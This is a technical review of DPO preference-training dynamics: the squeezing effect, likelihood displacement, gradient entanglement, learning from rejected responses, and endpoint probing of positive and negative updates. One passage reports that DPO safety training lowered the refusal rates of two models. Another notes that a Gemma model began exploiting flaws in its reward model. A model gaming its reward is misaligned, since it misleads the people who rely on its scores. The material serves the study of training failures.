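Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named the pattern in the third row of the table the squeezing effect. They prove that a single negative step on a softmax classifier with fixed input features always lowers the probability of the pushed-down option and always raises that of the most likely remaining option. The other effects they describe are not guaranteed. Likely options tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, and both tendencies get stronger when the distribution is more peaked or the pushed-down option is less likely.

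In a classifier over 50 options, the effect of a negative step, which lowers one option's probability, depended on the starting distribution and on which option was lowered. When all the options were about equally likely, the lost probability spread evenly over the rest. When a handful of options held most of the probability and the step lowered the most likely one, the others in that handful gained. When the step instead lowered an option with a probability of about $10^{-5}$, the single most likely option gained and all the others fell, including the rest of the handful.

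Whether this matters for DPO depends on how probable the rejected responses are under the model being trained. Off-policy responses often contain many improbable tokens. Responses the model has just sampled are usually more probable, which Ren and Sutherland suggest is one reason on-policy DPO tends to work better.

Unlike the classifier's logits, a language model's logits all depend on the same parameters, so a training step on one response also changes the logits of other responses. Ren and Sutherland approximate the change in an observed response's log-probability as a product of three factors. The first is the softmax gradient on the trained response, the second measures how much a parameter change that moves the trained response's logits also moves the observed response's logits, and the third converts logit changes into changes in log-probability. Training on a response therefore moves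 the log-probabilities of similar responses in the same direction.

To test this, they trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from the Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses and of several extra ones: rephrasings of each, answers to unrelated questions, and scrambled words. During supervised fine-tuning, the probability of the preferred response rose steadily. During DPO, it rose briefly at most and then fell, as did the probabilities of all the other responses. As the similarity factor implies, rephrasings of the preferred response fell in probability more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected one, although the model had trained on neither.

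The missing probability went to the model's most likely tokens. Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred response and added up the log-probabilities. Over eight epochs (passes through the data) of DPO, the total rose from −113 to −63, which shows that the model had become much more certain of its top choices. By comparison, supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the preferred response itself from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens may not form a good answer, or even the answer the model would write, because each is predicted from the preceding text of the preferred response, not from the model's own output.

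### Why the preferred response can fall

Squeezing alone doesn't explain why the *preferred* response loses probability, since DPO pushes that response up with the same weight it uses to push the rejected one down. At any position where the two responses share the preceding text, the softmax side effects cancel exactly, because the positive step lowers every logit by $\eta p_v$ and the negative step raises it by the same amount. This leaves a net change of $+\eta$ to the preferred token's logit and $-\eta$ to the rejected token's. In the four-token example, preferring B to D gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.54, 0.05 and 0.005, a large gain for B. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation but argue that squeezing still dominates once the two responses have diverged.

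Yet the probability of the preferred response can fall even when the cancellation is exact. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned three open models on the preferred tokens for one epoch. They then trained each model with DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt, with one-token responses, and repeated the experiment ten times with different prompts. Each prompt contained a statement for the model to agree or disagree with. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged across runs.

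| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Notable gainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless when the probability goes to another spelling of the same answer, but in three of these four cases some of it went to words with a different or opposite meaning.

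Their explanation is based on how the model computes logits. The logit of token $v$ is $z_v = W_v \cdot h$, where $h$ is a vector representing the text so far and $W_v$ is the token's own vector. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, where $y^+$ is the preferred token and $y^-$ the dispreferred one, so it raises the logit of every token whose vector points that way. For example, if the vectors were single numbers, with No at −1, Never at −2 and Yes at +1, preferring No to Never would move $h$ by $-1-(-2) = +1$. No's logit would fall by 1, Never's would fall by 2 and Yes's would rise by 1. The margin between No and Never would grow as intended, but Yes would also become more likely.

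Training also changes the token vectors, which by itself raises the preferred token's probability, so whether that probability rises or falls overall depends on which effect is larger. The more similar the two tokens' vectors are, the less the probability rises, or the more it falls. Razin and colleagues prove this for the rate of change at a given moment, with a single training pair and a simplified model in which $h$ is a free parameter instead of the output of a network.

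For longer responses, the same analysis leads to a similarity measure they call the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity). Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the model's vectors $h$ along the preferred and rejected responses. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2$$

and a high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. To check it, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each. The higher the group's score, the more the preferred responses fell, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring groups they rose. Two simpler measures, the number of edits separating the responses and the similarity of their final vectors, didn't predict the falls. High-scoring pairs did tend to have longer rejected responses, so the raw score partly reflects length.

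Safety training with DPO can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the training favours refusals. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most harmful requests, sampled two responses to each harmful prompt from the model itself, and used DPO to favour refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the model was mostly learning to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised term to the loss did.

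The models generated these responses themselves, so on-policy data doesn't reliably prevent displacement. This is evidence that displacement isn't caused only by pushing down improbable text.

### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a condition that doesn't depend on the model's architecture. Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the parameters by $\eta w(g^+ - g^-)$, so for small steps

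$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^+) \approx \eta w\big(\|g^+\|^2 - g^+\!\cdot g^-\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^-) \approx \eta w\big(g^+\!\cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2\big)$$

Each change depends on both gradients, which is why Yuan and colleagues speak of entanglement. There are three cases:

- If the inner product $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ is smaller than both squared lengths, the preferred response rises and the rejected one falls.
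- If it lies above $\|g^+\|^2$ and below $\|g^-\|^2$, both fall.
- If it lies above $\|g^-\|^2$ and below $\|g^+\|^2$, both rise.

The inner product of $g^+$ and $g^-$ can't exceed both of their squared lengths. The margin grows by $\eta w\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$ whether both responses become more likely, both become less likely, or only the preferred one becomes more likely. For example, if the squared lengths are 4 for $g^+$ and 9 for $g^-$ and the inner product is 5, the preferred response's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected one's by 4, in units of $\eta w$, so the margin grows by 3.

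The CHES score has the same form as the condition for the preferred response's log-probability to fall, but it uses summed hidden vectors instead of gradients. Razin and colleagues therefore offer one explanation of why the inner product of the gradients gets large. Yuan and colleagues tested their own account on summaries of Reddit posts, using Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and on simpler sentiment tasks with GPT-2. On the summaries, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses tended to rise and fall together.

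The condition is the cleanest of the three results because it follows from calculus alone. It describes only how one small step affects the pair that produced it. In real training, thousands of other pairs also affect the same response's probability, and $g^+$ and $g^-$ change as the model does.

### From one step to a whole run

Several groups have measured likelihood displacement over whole training runs, but they infer its causes from one-step results. Ren and Sutherland extend one-step results to a whole run by assuming that the relative influence of examples on one another stays fairly stable during training, an assumption they checked on an image classifier and on language models.

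They also tested squeezing by changing the supervised fine-tuning that comes before DPO. Longer fine-tuning makes the model's output distribution more peaked and the rejected responses less likely, which should make squeezing worse, and the probabilities of the tracked responses did fall faster in their runs. They then fine-tuned a 1.8-billion-parameter model on both the chosen and rejected responses, so that the rejected ones would be more likely when DPO began pushing them down. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than the standard one, winning 47% of comparisons with it. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku. With Claude as the judge, it won only 52% after two epochs and 54% after six.

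Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, tried the same remedy on Pythia-410M and got a different result. The preferred response's log-probability fell by 12.2, compared with 11.9 under ordinary DPO, although unrelated responses lost less. They also found that the change in the preferred response's log-probability varied widely between models trained with the same method. On Anthropic-HH, ordinary DPO lowered it by 6.2 on Qwen1.5-7B and by 0.06 on LLaMA-7B, while on UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B showed an increase of 1.1. All these models use the same softmax, so its gradient alone can't predict how much the preferred response's log-probability will rise or fall.

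Later theoretical work has mostly refined the explanation of what negative updates do. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks well below the preferred ones. The loss on such pairs is small, but the DPO weight often doesn't shrink enough to suppress their gradient. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces the effect to directions in which the loss curves sharply, where negative updates quickly increase the model's errors. It uses "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as synonyms, although the first refers to a peak gaining probability and the second to the preferred response losing it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, using a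 score for each token to identify harmful tokens before the update.

### Weakening the push on unlikely responses

If pushing down improbable text causes the damage, then weakening only that push should prevent it. Mouiche and Bahi do this by multiplying the rejected response's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a gate

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(s - \tau)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, $\tau = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 50$. At $s = 0.20$ the gate is 0.99 and training proceeds almost as usual. At 0.10 it is 0.5, and at 0.05 it is 0.08. A variant sets $s$ to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, so that a few very unlikely tokens can trigger it, with a lower threshold of 0.005. The software treats $g$ as a constant when differentiating.

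These are the results on Pythia-410M with Anthropic-HH, as changes in log-probability from the start of DPO:

| Method | Margin | Preferred response | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Gated DPO (mean) | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gated DPO (percentile) | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |

With gating, the probability of the preferred response rose slightly instead of falling, but the margin between the preferred and rejected responses was smaller. The probability of the preferred response also rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried.

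This is weaker evidence for the squeezing account than it appears, because the gate also strengthens *positive* learning, as Mouiche and Bahi point out, and that could itself have rescued the preferred response. The gate sits inside the loss, so it lowers the margin that sets the weight shared by both responses. In the worked pair from the previous section, the preferred response had changed by −1 and the rejected one by −7, and the weight was 0.035. A gate of 0.08 cuts the push against the rejected response to about 0.004 but raises the push towards the preferred one to 0.051.

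IPO and Cal-DPO, in the last two rows of the table, removed most or all of the fall without a gate or any check on how likely the rejected response is. IPO aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, and Cal-DPO ties the implicit rewards to fixed targets. Stopping the margin from growing without limit may therefore matter as much as protecting unlikely responses in particular.

GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 chose the gated models' answers over those of the ungated models in 52% to 69% of cases, depending on the comparison. With only 30 prompts, the lower end of that range is hard to tell from chance.

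### How much negative learning a fixed dataset can bear

Huo and colleagues ask a related question about old data: at what point does reusing the same bad examples stop helping? The answer in their theory depends on the total positive weight $p$ and the total negative weight $q$ in the dataset. While $q$ is smaller than $p$, training can settle at a stable point beyond the one that positive examples alone would give, on the side away from the negative examples. If the positive examples average 1 and the negative ones average 0 on some scale, the stable point is

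$$1 + \frac{q/p}{1 - q/p}$$

which is 2 when $q/p$ is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 10 when it is 0.9. At $q = p$ the model drifts without settling, and beyond that no stable point exists.

By the same theorem, a token's final probability under a softmax is its positive weight minus its negative weight, divided by $p - q$. Suppose two tokens have positive weights of 6 and 4 and negative weights of 1 and 2. Their probabilities settle at 71% and 29%, compared with 60% and 40% for positive learning alone. If the second token's negative weight reached 4, its probability would head towards zero, as it always does for a token that appears only in bad examples.

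Huo and colleagues tested this in a small simulated task in which the model chooses a number from a bell curve and receives a reward that depends on its choice. As they strengthened the negative examples, reward first rose above the level of positive-only training, then fell, and at the highest strengths the model collapsed. They had built the initial rise into the task by placing the best choice beyond the positive examples, on the side away from nearby negative ones, so the collapse is more informative. Removing the negative examples closest to the model's current choices hardly changed the collapse, but removing or capping the remote ones prevented it.

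That result doesn't transfer directly to text. On a bell curve, the push from a negative example grows without limit as the model moves away from it. In a softmax, the push on the token's logit never exceeds 1, so the push from a remote example stays steady instead of growing. Huo and colleagues propose DRPO, which leaves a negative example's weight unchanged until the example becomes sufficiently improbable, then reduces the weight exponentially with $-\log p_y$. In a softmax, this slows the decline in a repeatedly rejected token's probability from exponential to polynomial.

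DRPO was tested on a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining four given numbers to reach a target. All methods trained on the same frozen set of correct and incorrect answers. DRPO reached a pass@8 of 15.7%, against 14.0% for training on correct answers alone and 14.2% for scaling down all the negative examples equally. These results use each method's best settings and only two random seeds, so a gap of under two points is suggestive at most. Standard DPO did much worse, at 8.5%, and only 66% of its answers were valid arithmetic expressions, compared with 99% for DRPO.

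### Learning from rejected responses alone

If plain negative learning fails for lack of a target, supplying one should allow a model to learn from bad examples only. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, maximise

$$J(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

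Their derivation starts from an ideal model, which is the reference model with its bad responses removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. If the reference model has the four-token distribution from earlier and raters reject B and D, the ideal model gives A a probability of 0.88 and C a probability of 0.12.

The KL term here runs in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF and averages over the reference model's responses. Since $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is fixed, maximising $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$ is the same as maximising $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log\pi_\theta]$, which is positive learning on responses sampled from the reference model. The objective therefore includes substantial positive learning, even though the method uses only negative feedback. The total positive weight is $\beta$ and the total negative weight is 1, so by Huo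 and colleagues' reasoning, training should be stable only if $\beta$ is above 1.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0 to 2 on simulated control tasks. The version that learned only from rejected actions needed a value above 1 to work well, and could collapse quickly with no KL term. The version that learned only from accepted actions was insensitive to $\beta$.

The same held for a language model, Gemma 2B, trained on 500,000 prompts with four sampled responses each. A reward model labelled the top two responses to each prompt as accepted and the bottom two as rejected. Gemma learned from the rejected responses alone when $\beta$ was large enough. It learned faster from both kinds together, but it also started exploiting flaws in the reward model soonest, after which its answers got worse by an independent measure.

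The largest benefit from negative examples came in a robot-stacking task with 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them poor. A policy trained to imitate all the attempts earned an average reward of 24, and adding extra weight on the accepted actions raised this to 26. Imitating all the attempts while pushing down the rejected actions earned 77, and combining all three earned 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues limited the labelled data to the first 40,000 attempts, which contained few good examples, and they caution that the effect might be smaller in more natural settings.

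## Which part moves a DPO-trained model toward its final answers

DPO trains on pairs of responses, but the trained model usually answers a prompt with a response that isn't in any of the pairs. Tracking the likelihoods of the paired responses therefore doesn't explain how the model came to give its final answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, and Why?*, collect the final model's responses, then return to checkpoints saved during training and measure which part of the update was making those responses more likely.

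### Endpoint probing

Take a set of prompts $x'$ and the responses $y'$ that the final model gives to them. These responses are the endpoints. At any earlier checkpoint, the endpoint loss measures how unlikely they still are:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',\,y')}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

A training step on some loss $\mathcal{L}$ moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$. To first order, the endpoint loss changes by the step multiplied by its own gradient:

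$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}(\theta - \eta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}(\theta) - \eta\,\mathcal{G}, \qquad \mathcal{G} = \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$$

The score $\mathcal{G}$ is the dot product of the two gradients. When it is positive, the step makes the final answers more likely, and when it is negative, the step makes them less likely. Earlier researchers used similar dot products to trace which training examples had influenced a model's prediction. Wang and colleagues apply the idea to the parts of an objective. Because a dot product is additive, the scores of positive and negative learning sum to the score of the whole DPO update:

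$$\mathcal{G}(\mathcal{L}^+) + \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{L}^-) = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{L}^+ + \mathcal{L}^-)$$

The four-token distribution from the previous section, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 for A to D, makes a small example. Suppose that a DPO pair prefers B to D and that the model's only parameters are its four logits. The scores below are in units of the DPO weight:

| Final answer | Positive part (raise B) | Negative part (lower D) | Total |
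|---|---|---|---|
| B | +0.86 | −0.14 | +0.72 |
| A | −0.44 | +0.16 | −0.28 |

If the final model answers B, positive learning helps and negative learning slightly hinders, because lowering D makes A more likely and B less likely. If the final model answers A, the roles are reversed. Both rows have the same model, pair and update, so the role of each part depends on the endpoint as well as the objective.

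The endpoints are the responses the final model writes, so they are unknown until training ends. If a run ended in gibberish, the updates that led to it would get positive scores. Endpoint probing measures target shaping, which is movement toward the model's final responses, and a high score is not evidence that those responses are good. Wang and colleagues make the same point and judge quality by separately comparing finished answers.

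### How far to trust a first-order score

The approximation drops every term beyond the first. A standard result of calculus limits the error this causes:

$$\big|\,\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} + \eta\,\mathcal{G}\,\big| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,K\,\eta^2\,\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\|^2$$

Here $\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the true change in the endpoint loss and $K$ is the loss's greatest curvature along the step. The predicted change shrinks in proportion to $\eta$ and the error limit in proportion to $\eta^2$, so the prediction is accurate for small steps. In the example where the final answer is B, the predicted rise in the log-probability of B is 0.72 for a step with $\eta w = 1$, and the true rise is 0.59. For a step one tenth as large, they are 0.072 and 0.071.

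The bound also implies that the score has the right sign whenever its absolute value exceeds $\tfrac12 K\eta\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\|^2$, so the sign is more reliable when the score is far from zero.

Wang and colleagues checked the approximation on a real model by applying gradient updates at checkpoints of their DPO and PPO runs. For each batch, they compared the actual change in the endpoints' log-likelihood with the score. The two agreed at most checkpoints. They offer this only as a check on the score's sign and trend, which is nearly all the later argument relies on for a single step.

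The steps between checkpoints are harder to cover, since the DPO checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Wang and colleagues argue that a score at one checkpoint also indicates the trend over the steps that follow. Their derivation sums over many steps and gives a dot product of the two gradients with a matrix $A$ between them, which accounts for how gradients change along the path. They then replace $A$ with a single positive number, which would not change the sign of the score.

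That replacement isn't valid in general. Suppose $A$ leaves one parameter's contribution unchanged and halves the other's, and the two gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1.2). Their plain dot product is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, but including $A$ makes it 1 − 0.6 = +0.4. The sign is guaranteed to stay the same only when the two gradients are aligned or opposed strongly enough to outweigh the difference between $A$ and the identity matrix. Scores are therefore least reliable near zero, which matters because the most interesting events in a DPO run are those where a score changes sign.

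The score also doesn't account for the optimiser. It uses raw gradients, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of that parameter's gradients. Suppose the endpoint loss has gradient (1, −2) and a component of the objective has gradient (3, 1). The score is +1, so the component appears to reduce the endpoint loss. If AdamW rescales the component's gradient to (1, 1), the dot product becomes −1 and the actual step would increase that loss.

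A small learning rate also provides less assurance under AdamW. For Pythia-2.8B the learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and the training code capped the gradient's length at 1, so a plain gradient step could be at most $5 \times 10^{-7}$ long. AdamW can move each of the 2.8 billion parameters by about that amount, for a total length of up to about 0.026. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out AdamW and suggest building the optimiser's state into the score. This looks feasible because, at any given step, AdamW multiplies the gradients of both parts by the same factors, so their contributions would still add up.

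### Three phases of a DPO run

The main experiments used Pythia-2.8B. Its developers documented its training thoroughly, so Wang and colleagues could be sure that it had no earlier exposure to preference data. They fine-tuned it on example conversations from UltraChat-200k, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback with $\beta = 0.1$ and batches of 32 pairs. The endpoints were the final model's answers to prompts from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF, which was not used in training. The model generated these answers by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers computed scores from 500 training examples and 500 endpoints, and they repeated the experiment three times.

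The score of the full DPO update stayed clearly positive throughout. Most of training therefore moved the model steadily toward the answers it ended up giving, which is how one would expect supervised learning to behave. (PPO's score, by contrast, stayed close to zero.)

Early in training, positive learning moved the model toward the endpoints and negative learning moved it away. Negative learning's score overtook positive learning's at around step 3,500, and after about step 5,500 positive learning was moving the model away from the endpoints. Measurements were taken only every 1,000 steps, so these figures are estimated between neighbouring checkpoints and the changes could have come several hundred steps earlier or later.

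The signs of the scores also show how each kind of response relates to the final answers. Positive learning raises the preferred responses, so a positive score means that raising them makes the endpoints more likely. Negative learning lowers the rejected responses, so a positive score for it means that *raising* them would make the endpoints less likely. Averaged over the training pairs, this gives three phases:

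| Steps (approximate) | Positive learning | Negative learning | Raising preferred responses | Raising rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3,500 | helps | hinders | makes endpoints likelier | makes endpoints likelier |
| 3,500 to 5,500 | helps | helps | makes endpoints likelier | makes endpoints less likely |
| After 5,500 | hinders | helps | makes endpoints less likely | makes endpoints less likely |

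DPO works as its name suggests only in the middle phase, when moving toward the preferred responses would bring the model closer to its final answers and moving toward the rejected ones would take it further away. At the start, the final answers resemble both kinds of response more than they resemble the model's current output, so moving toward either kind would help. By the end, moving toward either kind would take the model away from its final answers.

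This last phase fits Ren and Sutherland's finding that, during DPO, preferred and rejected responses both lost probability while the model's most likely tokens gained it. Wang and colleagues draw the same connection. In their account, the data contain no target for negative learning, but the squeezing effect directs it toward responses that are already likely under the model.

They also describe the hindering part as a useful restraint. In their account, negative learning early on keeps the model from relying too heavily on the preferred responses, and positive learning later keeps the negative updates from causing a collapse. The scores alone can't establish this. Yuan and colleagues found that preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt often have similar gradients, so raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other will tend to have opposite effects on almost any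 third response. Some opposition between the two parts would therefore appear even if neither was a useful restraint. Testing for such a restraint requires removing one part and evaluating the resulting model.

Wang and colleagues repeated the measurements on Qwen3-1.7B, also trained on UltraFeedback, and again found that both parts of DPO contributed to the final answers. That run used batches of 512 pairs and far fewer steps, so its step numbers aren't comparable with Pythia's. The qualitative agreement is useful because the models come from different developers and were trained differently.

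Several measurement choices could have affected the curves, including the use of greedy decoding. When the Pythia endpoints were instead sampled at a temperature of 0.3, the pattern was much the same, apart from a small deviation at step 4,000. This is a weak test, though, because sampling at such a low temperature mostly produces the same tokens as greedy decoding.

A more important caveat is that Wang and colleagues left out the 4–6% of small batches with exceptionally large gradients at each DPO checkpoint. These batches tended to have strongly negative scores, and including them noticeably changed the DPO curves. They were excluded to imitate gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update in real training. But clipping shortens a large gradient without changing its direction, so these batches could still have influenced the real run. The published curves therefore describe typical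 batches well but leave out part of what training did. The excluded share was stable across runs, and the exclusions didn't cluster in any phase, so the filter is unlikely to have caused the exchange itself.

The scores also use log-likelihoods divided by response length, to reduce the influence of long answers. DPO sums token log-probabilities without dividing by length. If the division applies to the training pairs as well as to the endpoints, a long response counts for less in the score than it did in training.

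Wang and colleagues also computed separate scores for the lower, middle and upper layers of the network. In DPO, the scores for the lower and upper layers followed the overall curve, while those for the middle layers differed from it, which they attribute to a stronger effect of negative learning there. These scores measure the whole DPO update, so they are only indirect evidence of where the effects of positive and negative learning might differ.

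### Why the two parts change places

The softmax gradient pushes a preferred token up less as the token becomes more likely, and pushes a rejected token down more as the token becomes less likely. This suggests that positive learning should weaken during training while negative learning strengthens and eventually dominates.

Wang and colleagues measured the gradients of positive and negative learning throughout DPO. The two were of the same order of magnitude, and the positive gradient was consistently larger. Negative learning still came to contribute more to the model's movement toward its final answers.

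This is possible because a score depends on direction as well as size. The score is the product of the length of the component's gradient, the length of the endpoint gradient, and the cosine of the angle between them. If the endpoint gradient has length 1, a positive part of length 10 with a cosine of −0.01 scores −0.1, while a negative part of length 6 with a cosine of 0.05 scores +0.3. In the DPO run, the gradients changed mainly in direction.

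The DPO weight can't account for the exchange within a single pair, because it multiplies both parts equally and is never negative. It could contribute across a dataset, because pairs the model has learned lose weight during training and the rest count for more. The average direction of each part can therefore change even if no individual pair's gradients do.

Wang and colleagues favour overfitting to the preferred responses as the explanation. Positive learning always moves the model toward the particular responses in the dataset. At first, this teaches the model things that carry over to other prompts. Later, the remaining gradient is mostly about the details of those responses, and fitting them makes the model's answers to new prompts less like its final answers. The direction of negative learning depends on the model's own distribution, which becomes a better guide as the model improves.

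To test this, they built new endpoints from the final model's answers to the UltraFeedback prompts used in training, instead of HH-RLHF prompts. With these endpoints, the exchange disappeared. Overfitting would produce this result, since fitting the details of the preferred responses should keep helping on the prompts those responses belong to.

However, the test changes two things at once. The model did not train on the new prompts, and they also come from a different dataset. UltraFeedback collects instructions from a range of sources, while the HH-RLHF prompts come from conversations between people and an AI assistant. Late in training, the model might have been learning lessons that held for UltraFeedback-style prompts in general, including unseen ones, but carried over badly to HH-RLHF. That failure to transfer between kinds of prompt would not require the model to have memorised anything.

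Testing the model on UltraFeedback prompts it hadn't trained on would distinguish between the two explanations. If the exchange reappeared, overfitting to the training examples would be the better explanation; otherwise, the difference between datasets would be. Wang and colleagues already set aside part of UltraFeedback for tuning, so suitable prompts exist.

PPO, which learns from the model's own fresh samples, shows no such exchange. But it also differs from DPO in giving each token its own advantage and using an explicit reward, so the comparison can't establish whether fresh samples prevent the exchange.

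A more direct test would be to probe DPO on pairs that the model generates as it trains. Because these pairs would keep changing, the model would have no fixed set of preferred responses to memorise. If the two parts still changed places, any overfitting would have to be to something more general, such as the training prompts or the preferences of the judge that ranks the responses.

Which part dominates also depends on whether the model had supervised fine-tuning before DPO. When Wang and colleagues skipped fine-tuning, positive learning dominated the movement toward the final answers and negative learning had little influence. Gradient size again does not explain the difference, since the two parts had gradients of similar magnitude with or without fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning brings the model to a point where it readily overfits the preferred responses,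 after which negative learning can dominate.

The squeezing effect offers another explanation. A model that hasn't had supervised fine-tuning has a flatter distribution, which weakens the effect, so negative learning spreads probability over many alternatives and does little to move the model toward any particular one. This would produce the same curves without any overfitting. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations, and both could be right.

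Wang and colleagues relate this to two variants of DPO that can reportedly work without supervised fine-tuning. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) can give good examples larger weights, and contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) adds a supervised term on the preferred responses. Both put extra emphasis on positive learning, which might serve the same purpose as fine-tuning. They acknowledge that this is an after-the-fact interpretation of existing methods.

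### What happens when one part is missing

Omitting negative learning early in training might help if it hinders the model's progress then. Wang and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B by leaving it out for the first 3,000 steps. In a separate run, they started from the 6,000-step checkpoint of ordinary DPO and continued training without positive learning. Each run omitted one part during the period when that part's score was negative.

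The changes lowered the win rate, destabilised training or did both. Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3-8B behaved similarly. A part of the update can therefore move a model away from its final answers and still make the finished model better. This is possible because removing that part leads the model to different final answers, and the scores from the original run don't apply to them.

The late ablation is easier to interpret. Without positive learning, the update only makes responses less likely, and in Huo and colleagues' theory, training on a fixed dataset has no stable point once the negative weight exceeds the positive weight. Wang and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from a simplified model of training near the distribution that generated the data. In that model, a small deviation from the distribution shrinks exponentially under positive learning and grows exponentially under negative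 learning. In the time positive learning takes to reduce a deviation to 37% of its size, negative learning enlarges it to 2.7 times its size. Wang and colleagues describe these derivations as stylised illustrations, and the ablation is better evidence that late positive learning prevents a collapse.

The early ablation is harder to interpret because removing negative learning also tends to keep the DPO weight higher for longer, which strengthens positive learning.

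The rejected responses may also become more likely. Mouiche and Bahi, whose gate weakens the push against unlikely rejected responses, explain this with a first-order analysis. The two responses share a prompt and the model's representation of the vocabulary, so their gradients often point in similar directions, and raising the preferred response's probability tends to raise the rejected one's too. The negative push normally outweighs this effect, but not when the gate is nearly closed. In one gated run on LLaMA-7B, the rejected responses' log-probability rose by 2.17 even though the objective was still pushing it down. A run with no negative part would be at least as prone to this. The lower win rate in the early ablation could therefore come from losing the restraint on the preferred responses, from a stronger positive push, or from rejected responses becoming more likely.

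### Controlled DPO

The ablations switch a part off completely. Controlled DPO moves gradually from one part to the other, following the order in which the parts led in the endpoint scores. It uses a number $\lambda$ that is 0 until step $t_1$, rises in a straight line, and reaches 1 at step $t_2$:

$$\lambda = \max\Big(\min\Big(\frac{t - t_1}{t_2 - t_1},\, 1\Big),\, 0\Big)$$

The loss for a single pair is

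$$\ell = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[(1-\lambda)\,r^+ - \lambda\,r^-\big]\Big)$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses to the reference model. Differentiating as for ordinary DPO, the push that raises the preferred response has strength $(1-\lambda)w_\lambda$ and the push that lowers the rejected one has strength $\lambda w_\lambda$, with

$$w_\lambda = \beta\,\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(1-\lambda)\,r^+ - \lambda\,r^-\big]\Big)$$

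For the pair worked through earlier, with $r^+ = -1$, $r^- = -7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the strengths are as follows:

| Setting | Push raising the preferred response | Push lowering the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 0.052 | 0 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0 | 0.033 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.035 | 0.035 |

Controlled DPO is never equivalent to the ordinary DPO baseline. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the bracket is half the margin, so the loss is that of DPO with $\beta$ halved, here from 0.1 to 0.05. If controlled DPO does better, the cause may be the schedule or the looser constraint that comes with a smaller $\beta$.

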